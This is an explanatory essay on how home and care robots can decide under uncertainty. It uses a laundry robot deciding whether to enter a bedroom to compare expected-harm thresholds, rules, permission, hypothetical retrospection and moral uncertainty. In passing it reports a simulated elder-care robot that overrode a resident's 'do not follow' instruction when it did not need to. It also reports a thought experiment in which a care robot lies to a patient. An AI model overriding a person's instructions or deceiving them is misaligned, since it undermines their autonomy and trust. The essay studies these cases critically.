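Each action needs its own threshold, so no single cut-off inside the detector could suit them all. Vacuuming the corridor outside the bedroom is less intrusive than going in, so its D might be 10 and its threshold 1/11, or 9%. At the same 2.7%, the robot should vacuum the corridor but not enter the room. A small chance of disturbing someone is a reason to stay out, but a small chance that someone has collapsed is a reason to call for help. Suppose the detector also gives a probability of collapse, and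 that a needless call does a harm of 10 while failing to call when one is needed does a harm of 990. The robot should then call whenever that probability is above 10 ÷ (10 + 990), or 1%, so a 3% chance of collapse is enough.

### Acting on the most probable label

Many systems ignore the harms and act on the most probable label. With two states, this means using a threshold of 50%, which is correct only if D equals W. A laundry robot that worked this way would go in after every "free" reading as long as the base rate was below 90%.

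Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, describe what is lost when medical software passes on only its most likely diagnosis. In their hypothetical case, the software gives a patient with chest discomfort a 52% probability of reflux and a 30% combined probability of three dangerous causes. When each diagnosis is weighted by its own death rate, the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 5.57%. A system that recorded only "reflux" and looked up the risk for reflux patients would put it at 0.1%, because it ignores the probability of the other diagnoses and treats probable reflux as certain. A planner that receives only the word "free" makes the same errors, so it puts the risk of entering at zero when it is 1 in 37.

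Even with a confidence figure, a label doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a robot is 70% sure in each of two rooms that the person is reading. The remaining 30% is "on the phone" in one room and "undressed" in the other. In a similar numerical example from Humpherys and Jones, two cases have the same leading label at 70% confidence but carry risks of 1.3% and 27.7%.

They also show that a model's probabilities depend on the base rates in its training data. In another example, a model trained on nine "probably benign" breast images for every suspicious one gives an image a 70% probability of being "probably benign". In a clinic where the ratio is six to four, the same image should get only 28%, which changes both the risk and the most probable label. A robot trained on data from afternoons would need the same correction before working at dawn, when people are more likely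 to be asleep.

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, tested what happens when the costs of mistakes enter a vision system directly. They used a neural network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, person, building and so on. For each pixel, the network produces a probability for every class, and the usual rule picks the most probable one. The researchers left the network unchanged and replaced only this last step with a rule that picks the class with the lowest expected cost. An "altruistic" set of costs put the most weight on not missing people. An "egoistic" set protected only the passenger in the car. They called the usual rule, with all mistakes costing the same, "robotistic". For pixels showing people in the street ahead, the results were:

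| Costs | Share of person pixels found | Share of "person" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| Robotistic | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% |

Moving from equal to altruistic costs cut the missed pixels from about 5% to 0.2%. It also produced about thirteen times as many false positives, so a car using these labels might often brake for people who weren't there. The study counts pixels rather than whole pedestrians, and most of what the network missed was small parts of people half hidden behind cars or corners. The researchers chose the costs ad hoc, so the exact figures matter less than how much the results changed after a step that many engineers would regard as a technicality.

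Chan and colleagues saw an ethical problem in this. The network outputs probabilities, so somebody has to choose a rule for turning them into labels, and in the long run that choice amounts to weighing human lives against other things. Keeping the usual rule is also such a choice, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. They considered several ways to justify a decision about how bad each mistake is, including appeals to consequences, duty and opinion polls, but endorsed none of them. On one reading, a German ethics commission's report would forbid the system from ever mistaking a person for something else. In the laundry example, that means an infinite D and a threshold of zero, so the robot would never enter a room that might have somebody in it.

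### The cost of interruption and the Utilibot

Horvitz (1999) applied the same reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut compared the expected value of opening the calendar with that of doing nothing, and acted when the probability passed the point where the two were equal. This threshold rose if the user was absorbed in another task, because unwanted help would do more harm, and fell if the user was in a hurry, because failing to help would be worse. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold set directly still implies a judgement about those values.

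In the same year, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out the harm of waiting in more detail. For an email alert, they multiplied the rate at which the message loses value by the time until the user would have looked anyway. W in the laundry example should work the same way. If the resident will come out for a cup of tea in ten minutes, waiting does almost no harm.

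Horvitz and colleagues also considered delivering several messages with one interruption. Suppose the laundry robot also has post to deliver, and a late letter is as bad as late laundry. If delivering both is no more disturbing than delivering the laundry alone, W doubles and the threshold rises to 2/52, or 3.8%, so the robot should go in at 2.7%. Saving up errands can therefore make an entry worthwhile without better sensing.

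Later work put prices on interruptions. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, described a system that distinguished states of attention such as giving a presentation, private time and sleeping. Users said how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each state, and the system computed:

expected cost of interruption = Σ P(state | evidence) × cost of this interruption in that state

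This extends p × D to many states, each with its own D. Measuring D in dollars is convenient, but a rich guest and a poor one who mind an intrusion equally may name very different sums.

The researchers also had people label recordings of their own office work as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. Two models, each trained on one person's labels, predicted that person's levels correctly 73% and 64% of the time. When the researchers swapped the models, accuracy fell to 32% and 28%, worse than always guessing the person's most common level. The sample is tiny, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a robot can learn what disturbs one member of a household and apply it to another.

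*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a home robot, designed only on paper, that would make all its decisions by expected utility. One probability network would track the user's health through worn sensors, another would track hazards in the home, and a planner would choose the course of action with the best expected result for the user's well-being. For example, the robot would mop the kitchen floor when the user was least likely to walk across it while it was wet. Outcomes were scored from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for optimal vital signs, and a temperature of 104°F might score −800.

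Cloos held that vital signs keep such a scale from being arbitrary. They do fix its ends, but someone still has to decide whether a high fever is worth −800 or −300. The scale also has no obvious place for the harm in the laundry example, since a person surprised while undressed may have a healthy pulse. The design also left the hardest parts for later versions. The first version would serve one person in a laboratory with enough sensors to observe every relevant state. Version 2.0 would deal with sensor error, and version 3.0 would add a second person. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object to the single scale itself in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*.

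If a robot's planner is a language model, it may not follow the rule even when it has all the numbers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, including Horvitz, tested six models small enough to run on local hardware. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. Then they kept the evidence fixed and varied only the harm done by each of the two mistakes. The models often chose actions that didn't fit the probabilities they had just given, and their probability estimates shifted when the prompt included the harms. In the laundry example, the robot's estimate of the chance that someone is asleep would change because waking them would do more harm. Further training on worked examples improved the models substantially, including on unfamiliar subjects. For a two-way choice, a designer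 could also use ordinary code to compare the probability with W ÷ (W + D).

Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with irrelevant details. The right response was then to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision, since the threshold can't be calculated without both costs. Household instructions nearly always omit one or both costs too. "Take the laundry up" contains neither W nor D, so the robot can act on it only if somebody has already supplied those numbers.

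### Whether setting a threshold is a value judgement

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave an argument about science that applies closely to such numbers. Philosophers call it the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. It runs:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
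2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argued that we should demand much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. For a robot, the hypothesis is that the person behind the door is free, and whoever sets the threshold for accepting it makes the value judgement. A designer who lets the robot enter whenever the chance that the person is not free is below 5% is treating an intrusion as 19 times as bad as a needless wait, even if she chose 5% only because it is a familiar figure.

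Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that, according to tests, probably contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the children's doctor gets the wrong advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the monkeys' vet does. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would still be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let users decide according to their own values.

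The robot that should vacuum the corridor but stay out of the bedroom is in the same position, and Jeffrey's advice makes good engineering sense. The perception software should report 2.7%, and a separate part of the system should weigh the harms of each action. The value judgement remains, but in one place where people can find and change it.

Perception may still involve value judgements. Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities, and replied that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument fails as he stated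 it, but defends its conclusion with a more general argument about the form in which advisers have to report their results.

The 2.7% depends on a miss rate of 10%. Suppose that rate came from a test with 20 misses in 200 cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 6.5% to 15%. The choice between entering and waiting changes at a miss rate of 7.2%, which is inside that range. Someone had to decide that 200 cases were enough, and how many are enough depends on how bad it would be to get the miss rate wrong.

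Earlier choices also shape the probability. Chan and colleagues list the training data, the set of classes and the capacity of the model among the things that determine what a vision system can detect. The way the data is labelled matters too. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examined predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, including for patients whose true label nobody could know. Several ways of labelling these patients were equally justifiable. Models built on different choices performed about equally well on patients with known labels, but their predictions for the others could differ drastically. The same problem arises when a bedroom detector is trained on footage of a man lying still in the dark with his eyes closed. The people labelling the footage can call him asleep, call him awake or leave him out, and the resulting detectors may differ only in their predictions for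 people like him.

Calibrating a detector means choosing which homes and hours to draw data from. Figures from households where everyone works in the daytime will be wrong for a nurse who works nights and is asleep at three in the afternoon. The final judgment of a detector also carries inductive risk, the risk of harm from drawing a wrong conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point about a contest to predict people's life outcomes. If readers wrongly conclude from the scores that such outcomes are hard to predict, useful policies may suffer. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may trust algorithms too much.

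Jeffrey is therefore right about where a robot's software should weigh the harms. But a perception system that reports only probabilities still reflects its makers' judgements about which errors were worth working to prevent.

### Who should set the harms

The resident is the natural person to ask, since she knows how much she minds. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a system that, while it was learning, occasionally asked computer users to rate how interruptible they were. But each question is itself an interruption. A robot's owner's manual could instead include one question to answer in advance. With the afternoon figures, that question would be "Would you accept one intrusion in exchange for 36 prompt deliveries?", which is easier to answer than "How large is D?"

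Visitors are harder to provide for because a guest has usually never seen the settings, may mind an intrusion more than the resident does, and is the person the robot knows least about. Suppose the owner has set D at 10 and the guest would choose 100 if asked. The thresholds are then 9% and 1%, so at 2.7% the robot should go in under the owner's setting but wait under the guest's. Averaging the two values gives 55 and a threshold of 1.8%, so the robot should wait. But averaging gives everyone a reason to exaggerate, because a person who names 10,000 will always get their way.

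An owner who doesn't sleep in the room has a conflict of interest. A hotel, care home or landlord bears much of the cost of an idle robot, while guests, patients or tenants put up with the intrusions. There is therefore reason to expect owners to set D too low, even without ill will. Fogarty and colleagues suspected a similar bias in their judges. The conflict is starker with a car whose cost function favors its passenger, since the passenger may choose the car and the pedestrian has no say.

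For anyone who never opens the settings menu, the manufacturer will decide how the robot weighs the two harms. The manufacturer's one real advantage is that it can learn from complaints across thousands of homes. But it may have a reason to make the robot too willing to enter, because buyers notice a robot that never delivers anything, and the guests the robot walks in on are mostly not customers.

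Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the stakeholders who have to approve a system before its release, including owners, regulators and affected individuals. For the laundry robot, it seems reasonable to go further and assign each number according to who bears the harm. The owner can set W, since late laundry is mostly the owner's problem. The person in the room can raise D, and nobody else can lower it. For someone the robot doesn't recognize, the manufacturer's default for D should be high. This applies the strictest standard to everyone, which Jeffrey warned against, but with laundry the only harm is some needless waiting. The same arrangement would be dangerous for calling for help, because a high default for D could leave someone on the floor, and the person with the most at stake may be unable to answer.

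## Rules, permission and hindsight as alternatives to adding up harm

Even if the person in the room can raise D, her intrusion and the owner's late laundry still go into the same sum. Some philosophers object to the sum itself, whoever supplies the numbers. Their case against expected harm runs:

1. To compare expected harms, a robot needs a single scale on which one intrusion equals some number of needless waits.
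2. Intrusion and delay have no such scale in common.
3. A robot can wrong a person without harming them, and a sum of harms leaves such wrongs out.
4. Small conveniences to other people, however many, should not add up to a licence to intrude on someone.
5. Expected harm therefore cannot settle by itself whether the robot should go in.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, illustrate the second premise with a choice between an apple and a coin flip for a holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is clearly worth more than an apple, but nobody can say how much more, and 1,001 apples are hardly more tempting than 1,000. A defender of expected harm can reply that a household's choices imply a ratio between harms even if the household doesn't believe in one. A family that lets the robot in after a "free" reading in the late morning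 but not in the afternoon is acting as if an intrusion were between 36 and 171 times as bad as a needless wait. That is true, but the ratio only describes those choices and doesn't show that the family would stick to it in other cases.

The fourth premise gives a case where they probably wouldn't. A guesthouse's linen cupboard is inside an occupied bedroom, and 51 other guests are each waiting for a towel. If each delay causes a harm of 1 and the intrusion causes a harm of 50, the robot should go in even when it is certain the occupant is undressed.

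Hansson (2007) argues in *Hypothetical Retrospection* that standard risk-benefit analysis lets one person's gain cancel another's loss, which everyday morality generally does not allow. He proposes that everyone has a prima facie right (one that strong reasons can override) not to be exposed to risk by others. Without exceptions, this right would make social life impossible, since every driver, for example, puts pedestrians at risk. He therefore allows exposing a person to a risk if it is part of a wider exchange of risks and benefits from which she also gains.

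The resident in the laundry example could pass this test, because she gets 36 prompt deliveries for every intrusion, but the guest whose room contains the linen cupboard gets nothing. The test also limits the earlier advice to save up errands. Bringing the resident's own post along with her laundry is a fair reason to enter her room, but bringing everyone else's post to a desk there is not. One can still do the arithmetic separately for each person, but then there is no single total.

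### The sleeper who never finds out and the empty room

Supporting the third premise requires a case in which someone is wronged but not harmed. Suppose the robot comes in silently while the resident is asleep, leaves the laundry on the chair and goes, and she never finds out. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a stranger lets himself into a house without damaging the lock, naps in the owner's bed in clean pyjamas and leaves no trace. The stranger seems to wrong the owner, although it is hard to name any harm.

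Someone who defends deciding by expected harm has two replies. One is that a robot which enters whenever it expects to go unnoticed will sometimes wake people, and that residents who learn of the practice will no longer feel alone in their rooms. This is a good reason against the practice, but it explains what is wrong with this visit by the practice's effects on other occasions. The other reply is to add a penalty for entering without permission, whether or not anybody notices. The penalty must be large enough to affect the decision, but a penalty of 1 would already stop the robot from ever entering without permission, because the harm from waiting never exceeds 1. The calculation then depends almost entirely on whether the robot has permission.

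In the second case, the robot has an even chance of finding someone undressed and enters without knocking. The room is empty, so it harms nobody and intrudes on nobody. Expected harm handles this case well because it is calculated from the probabilities at the time of the decision. Entering had an expected harm of 25 and waiting had one of 0.5, so entering was a bad decision whatever the robot found. Hansson also judges decisions by what the decision-maker knew. In his example, a factory owner was right to install a fire alarm in a temporary building, even though it was never needed.

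It is debatable whether the robot wronged the resident if she was in the garden all along, since she was never really at risk. Either way, the robot's maker should count the entry as an error, even though nobody will complain.

### Rules and ethical governors

Rule-based robot ethics starts from what a robot may, must and must not do. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe an early version in their own robot software. The program checks each step of a plan against a list of forbidden actions. If a step is on the list, the program searches for a permitted alternative. If it finds none, it calls a separate moral reasoner, which can override the ban when leaving the action undone would be worse. Otherwise the plan fails. A second list contains forbidden states, which are often easier for people to name than every action that could lead to them. However, the software then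 has to work out what each goal implies, and that reasoning may never finish.

Other designers put the rules in an ethical governor, a separate layer of software that checks the actions a robot's planner proposes and blocks the unacceptable ones. People can then inspect and change the rules without modifying the planner.

Scheutz and Malle's main example is a care robot whose patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must get a remote supervisor's permission first, but the connection is down. It has a duty to relieve the pain and a duty not to give medication without permission, and it can't fulfil both. One way out is the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Because the robot cannot get permission, it can drop the duty to get it. But the formal argument treats "the patient is in pain" as an observed fact, while a robot that has only seen a grimace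 should assign that claim a probability.

The same gap appears in the rule "do not enter if she is undressed". The robot never knows whether the condition holds, so the designer has to choose among three versions:

- Any chance that she is undressed forbids entry. The robot can then never enter a room that might have her in it, because no reading brings the chance to zero.
- Only certainty forbids entry. The rule then never applies, because the robot is never certain.
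- A chance above some limit forbids entry. The rule then works, but a threshold has come back.

### Limits on the probability of breaking a rule

A moral limit of this kind still differs from the threshold W ÷ (W + D) because it does not rise with the benefits of entering. If the resident needs a shirt for an interview, the expected-harm threshold rises from 2% to 9%, but a 1% limit does not change. It also does not change when 51 guests want towels. Kolker and colleagues warn that tying the limit to the benefits could turn the theory into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, the view that only the total of good and bad results counts.

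Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that people who ignore all possibilities below a fixed probability will act differently depending on how they describe the world. Suppose the robot ignores anything below 1%, and that the 2.7% chance of disturbing someone consists of 0.9% asleep, 0.9% undressed and 0.9% distressed. The robot stays out if it treats these as one risk, but goes in if it treats them as three, because each is below the limit. Barrington adds that such people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. The robot would have no reason to come back in ten minutes, when the risk might have fallen from 0.9% to 0.1%. Designers can fix the second problem by having the robot compare expected harm when risks are below the limit, but to fix the first they must choose the categories in advance and stick to them.

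The philosopher Martin Smith defends a different limit, which sorts possibilities by how abnormal they are rather than how improbable. On this view, the robot probably couldn't ignore even a tiny chance that someone is changing in her own bedroom, because changing there is normal. This matches common sense, but an engineer would need a way to measure abnormality, which a robot's sensors don't provide.

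Another difficulty is that small risks add up. A robot that makes 200 deliveries, each with a 0.5% chance of finding someone undressed, stays below a 1% limit every time. But if the visits are independent, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one person undressed. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) answer this kind of objection by arguing that moral constraints protect individuals, so the limit should apply to each person separately.

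Their reply works for a hotel with 200 guests, each of whom faces a risk of 0.5%. It makes the problem worse in a home, where all 200 deliveries may go to the same woman. To keep her total risk below 1%, the robot would have to keep the risk on each visit to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, and no detector described so far is nearly that accurate. A household has to decide what period the limit covers, because a limit per visit may permit far more total risk than it seems to.

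### Rules about things the robot can observe

Designers can avoid much of this by tying rules to things the robot can easily check. A robot can follow "never go through a closed door" or "stay out of bedrooms between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m." without estimating anyone's state. Such rules are also easy to explain to a guest.

Such rules sometimes fail. Suppose a household agrees to shut the bedroom door when someone doesn't want company. People remember to do so 85% of the time, and the door is also shut on 30% of visits when the person is free. If the person should not be disturbed on 200 out of 1,000 visits, the door is open or ajar on 590 visits, including 30 when the person should not be disturbed. A robot that relied on the door alone would therefore have a 5.1% chance of disturbing someone each time it entered, compared with 2.7% for the detector.

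The two work much better together. If the robot also needs a "free" reading from the detector before it enters, and the detector's errors are unrelated to the door, it goes in on 507 visits and disturbs someone on 3 of them. That is 0.6%, well below the 2% threshold, so the robot can now deliver some laundry. It still stays out of empty rooms with closed doors, but that only delays the delivery.

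The resident can also control whether her door is shut, whereas she can't adjust the detector's miss rate. Somebody still has to decide how wide a gap counts as open, because a simple rule leaves half-open doors unclear.

### Permission and its limits

If the resident tells the robot "come in any time", an entry that would otherwise have wronged her becomes acceptable. It can still harm her, since a crash beside the bed will wake her. Suppose 40 of the 50 units in D stand for the wrong of coming in uninvited and 10 for the fright. Her permission removes the 40, which raises the threshold from 2% to 9%, so the robot should go in at 2.7%.

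How far the permission extends is less clear. A resident who says "come in any time" while handing over a basket of shirts has probably agreed to laundry deliveries, but perhaps not to vacuuming, visits at three in the morning or a camera that records. She also can't give permission on behalf of a guest who sleeps in the room next week. The robot thus also has to estimate the probability that the permission covers this visit. A cautious design would limit permission to the task, person and room that the speaker had in mind, and let her extend it explicitly.

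A person should also be able to withdraw permission easily. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur simulated a robot that follows an elderly resident around the house to record her daily activities. Before going into the bathroom, she tells it not to follow, and under its rules only she can lift the ban. When she never came out, a robot that kept strictly to the rules stayed outside for the rest of the simulation, while one that could bend them went in about 21 minutes after the start. But the rule-bending robot also went in at that point when she was only taking longer than usual, overriding her instruction unnecessarily. Ramanayake and Nallur attribute this to the robot's limited view of its surroundings.

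Permission for "any time" literally includes times when the person is asleep, but she may not have been thinking of those, and she can't change her mind while asleep. It seems safest to let permission cover sleep only if she mentioned it.

Even a clear "yes" from a person with dementia may not be enough permission for a robot to act. A woman may have agreed to the robot a year ago and now be terrified by a machine she doesn't remember. The robot should act on her refusal at once, because doing so usually only delays the task. It should be more careful about relying on her permission, since she may not understand what she is agreeing to, and her understanding may vary from hour to hour. The robot can't observe her understanding directly and is poorly placed to judge it. A relative can agree on her behalf, but may also be the one who benefits from the robot's work.

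### Looking back from each possible outcome

Hansson proposes hypothetical retrospection as a way to consider rights, duties and probabilities together without putting them on a single scale. The decision-maker imagines each way things could turn out and asks whether, looking back, her decision was right. This differs from fear of regret because she must judge the decision by what she knows and values when she makes it. Someone who turned down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, even though the decision was correct.

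Hansson advises finding, for each option, the outcome in which it would be hardest to defend. If an option would be acceptable in hindsight whatever happened, one should choose it. Otherwise, one should choose the option whose worst case is least unacceptable. He suggests that people take an accident more seriously when they imagine it concretely than when they read a figure in a table, but he had no data on whether the procedure changes decisions.

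Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into an algorithm in 2023 and extended it to sequences of actions in 2025. It works as follows:

1. For every possible outcome of every action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable, given that outcome and its probability.
2. It compares each argument with the arguments for the other actions, using two critical questions. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not? Was this action more likely to violate that principle than the other action?
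3. If both answers are yes, the other argument defeats this one. This means that there is "negative retrospection": the decision was open to criticism on the information available at the time.
4. The program adds up the probabilities of each action's defeated arguments and chooses the action with the lowest total. In the 2025 paper, Kolker and colleagues call this total non-acceptability.

Under the second question, the robot's choice can still be justified when bad luck makes something go wrong, if the alternative was at least as likely to break the same principle.

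In the 2023 paper, a university library system can recommend a book that other students have borrowed, which raises one student's chance of passing an exam but misuses the others' data. If passing the exam is the only value, the program recommends the book. If there is also a rule against misusing data, the program withholds the book because every outcome of recommending it breaks the rule, although the student then has a 70% chance of failing.

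For the laundry robot, take two duties, not intruding and finishing on time, and count a delivery as late only if the person was free:

| Outcome | Probability | Duty broken | Argument defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, person not to be disturbed | 2.7% | Not intruding | Yes |
| Enter, person free | 97.3% | None | No |
| Wait, person not to be disturbed | 2.7% | None | No |
| Wait, person free | 97.3% | Finishing on time | Yes |

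If the duties rank equally, entering has a 2.7% chance of negative retrospection and waiting has a 97.3% chance, so the robot should go in. (The formula in the 2025 paper counts every attack on an argument, which doubles both figures but doesn't change the choice.) Expected harm gave the opposite answer with D at 50. With equal duties, the algorithm favors entering whenever p is below 50%, which is the same as acting on the most probable label, because it takes into account how likely the robot is to break a duty but not how serious the breach would be.

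The 2025 method also allows people to rank moral theories. If not intruding ranks above not being late, lateness no longer counts against waiting. The total for waiting falls to zero while the total for entering stays at 2.7%, so the robot should wait. It should wait even if the chance of intruding is one in a million, because any risk of breaching the higher duty outweighs a certain breach of the lower one. The same thing happens in Kolker and colleagues' own example, in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. With equal ranking, the program has him steal it, but if Carla's life ranks first, he must stay at home and will probably die, because taking the insulin would put her at some risk. Kolker and colleagues had acknowledged a similar flaw in 2023, noting that a higher class of values wins however small its probability.

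Neither ranking suits the laundry robot. With a single theory that counts harm, and with D at 50 and W at 1, the algorithm selects waiting, but this only reproduces the expected-harm answer. Hansson's original procedure selects the option with the least bad worst case, whereas the algorithm selects the one with the smallest chance of criticism. His procedure would probably also lead the robot to wait, because late laundry is easier to defend than walking in on someone. But Hansson gives no method for measuring how unacceptable a worst case is, so a programmer would again have to judge that.

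### Uncertainty about which moral theory is right

Designers who can't decide between harm, rights and duties could give each theory some weight. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel built a robot called Immanuel that tests actions against several principles. In one example, a care robot falsely tells an old man that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises, and his health improves. The utilitarian principle permits the lie, but the principle of double effect rules it out because it forbids using something bad as a means to a good end. When principles disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask people what they think. Asking is sensible for general questions about lying, but a robot outside a bedroom might wake the sleeper by asking. The software could also represent uncertainty about what people value, but it treated the effects of actions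 as known.

The obvious way for a robot to combine moral theories without asking is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the robot's confidence in that theory, then add up the results. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using an imaginary firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. The robot can see a collapsed person in one room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door of the other. Counting expected lives favors the closed room, while a duty to the person in plain view favors the open one. The robot has only 1% confidence in the duty theory, but that theory's scores are in the thousands and the other's are −1 and −2, so the duty theory determines the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes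 a related problem, that improbable considerations with huge stakes can dominate a decision, and notes that it affects all the main approaches.

The laundry robot can run into the same trouble. Suppose it gives 99% confidence to counting harm, with the owner's D of 10, and 1% to a theory on which an intrusion scores −10,000 and lateness scores nothing. Counting harm alone favors entering, with an expected harm of 0.27 against 0.97 for waiting. But weighting the two theories by confidence gives 2.97 for entering and 0.96 for waiting, so the robot stays out because of a theory in which it has 1% confidence.

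Szabo and colleagues propose leaving out the most extreme scores before averaging, or using the median score. Under either method, the robot would go in. They concede that the median has a serious drawback, because a theory with more than half of the confidence always determines the result, however much is at stake under the others. All these methods also assume that scores can be compared across theories, and the objection to expected harm starts from the claim that they can't.

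### A medication robot with an adjustable character

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) combines several of these ideas in a simulated robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medication. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the pill. The robot can remind them again, record the missed dose for later review or alert a care worker. Its two rules forbid it to disobey the resident and require it to report to the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medication.

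An ethical governor checks each option against these rules and scores it for the resident's autonomy and wellbeing. It also consults a collection of cases judged by a care practitioner with over ten years' experience. The robot's "character" consists of three adjustable settings: the weight given to autonomy, the weight given to wellbeing and the level of risk accepted. The robot may break a rule only if the practitioner's judgements support doing so and breaking the rule fits the robot's character.

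The researchers tested four characters in six cases that varied the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. With a vital medicine such as insulin, every character alerted the care worker at the first opportunity. The characters differed most over a minor medicine such as a painkiller. With no earlier missed doses, the robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk reminded the resident again and then just recorded the missed dose. The robot that valued wellbeing alerted the care worker after the second broken promise. The robot that valued autonomy but avoided risk kept reminding the resident.

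Two ethicists rated every result from 1 to 5. Their 48 ratings average 4.1, and the only one below 3 was a 2 for a robot that kept asking the resident to take a minor medicine. But the researchers had told them to consider the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so a high rating may mean that the robot acted consistently rather than well. One ethicist gave the two robots that valued autonomy most only a 3 in one case, having expected them to override the practitioner.

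Ramanayake and Nallur assume that the robot detects with good accuracy whether the resident has taken the pill, and they never simulate a mistake. Even a good detector could often be wrong when it reports a missed dose. If the resident takes 95% of doses and the detector is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, then out of 1,000 doses it reports as missed about 48 of the 50 that were missed and about 48 of the 950 that were taken, so about half of its "not taken" readings are false.

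If the robot wrongly read a dose as "not taken", a care worker would often be sent, under the reporting rule, to someone who had done nothing wrong. Reminding the resident again could be worse, since a forgetful person might take a second dose. The character settings offer little protection because they govern the risk of missed medication, not of a wrong reading. The risk-avoiding robot was the one that kept reminding, so it would give the resident the most chances to take too much.

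## Looking again, waiting, knocking and asking

A robot that reads a dose as "not taken" can check the pillbox again before it alerts anyone. The laundry robot has similar options. Besides entering or staying out, it can look again, come back later, knock, or ask someone. Each option gives it information, and each has a cost. The value of information is the fall in expected harm from learning more before acting, minus the cost of learning it:

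value of information = expected harm of the best action now − expected harm of the best action after learning more − cost of learning

Suppose a knock does a harm of 0.3 if the person is free, because they have to answer, and 5 if they should not be disturbed. Suppose also that the response always reveals which is the case. The robot then makes the right choice every time, and the only harm left is that of the knock:

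expected harm of knocking = (1 − p) × 0.3 + p × 5

With the afternoon figures, the three actions compare as follows:

| Reading | Enter | Wait | Knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" (p = 2.7%) | 1.35 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| "Do not disturb" (p = 69%) | 34.6 | 0.31 | 3.55 |

After a "free" reading, the robot should knock, because the value of the information is 0.973 − 0 − 0.427, or 0.546. After a "do not disturb" reading, it should wait. Knocking would still remove all doubt, but removing it is worth only 0.31, and the penalty for knocking is 3.55.

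With these harms, entering is best when p is below 0.66%, knocking is best between 0.66% and 12.3%, and waiting is best above that. When the robot couldn't knock, it had to wait on every visit, for a total harm of 800 over 1,000 visits. If it knocks after each of the 740 "free" readings and waits otherwise, the total falls to 396. This improvement requires both the detector and the knock, because a robot that knocked on every visit without looking first would have a 20% chance of disturbing someone each time, and an expected harm of 1.24 per visit, compared with 0.8 for always waiting.

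### A second reading

Looking again may be better still. Of the 740 visits with a "free" reading, 20 are to someone who should not be disturbed. If the errors in the two readings are independent, a second reading correctly identifies 18 of those 20 and confirms 648 of the 720 visits on which the person is free. Two "free" readings therefore leave 2 bad visits in 650, a risk of 0.3%. Entering after the second reading has an expected harm of 0.15, against 0.31 for knocking and almost 1 for waiting, so the robot can go in without knocking.

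On the other 90 visits, the readings conflict and cancel out, so p returns to the base rate of 20% and the robot should wait. Averaged over all 740 visits, looking again before acting has an expected harm of 0.23, compared with 0.43 for knocking straight away. A second look is therefore worthwhile if the look itself adds less than about 0.2 to the expected harm, but pointing a camera into a bedroom can be intrusive.

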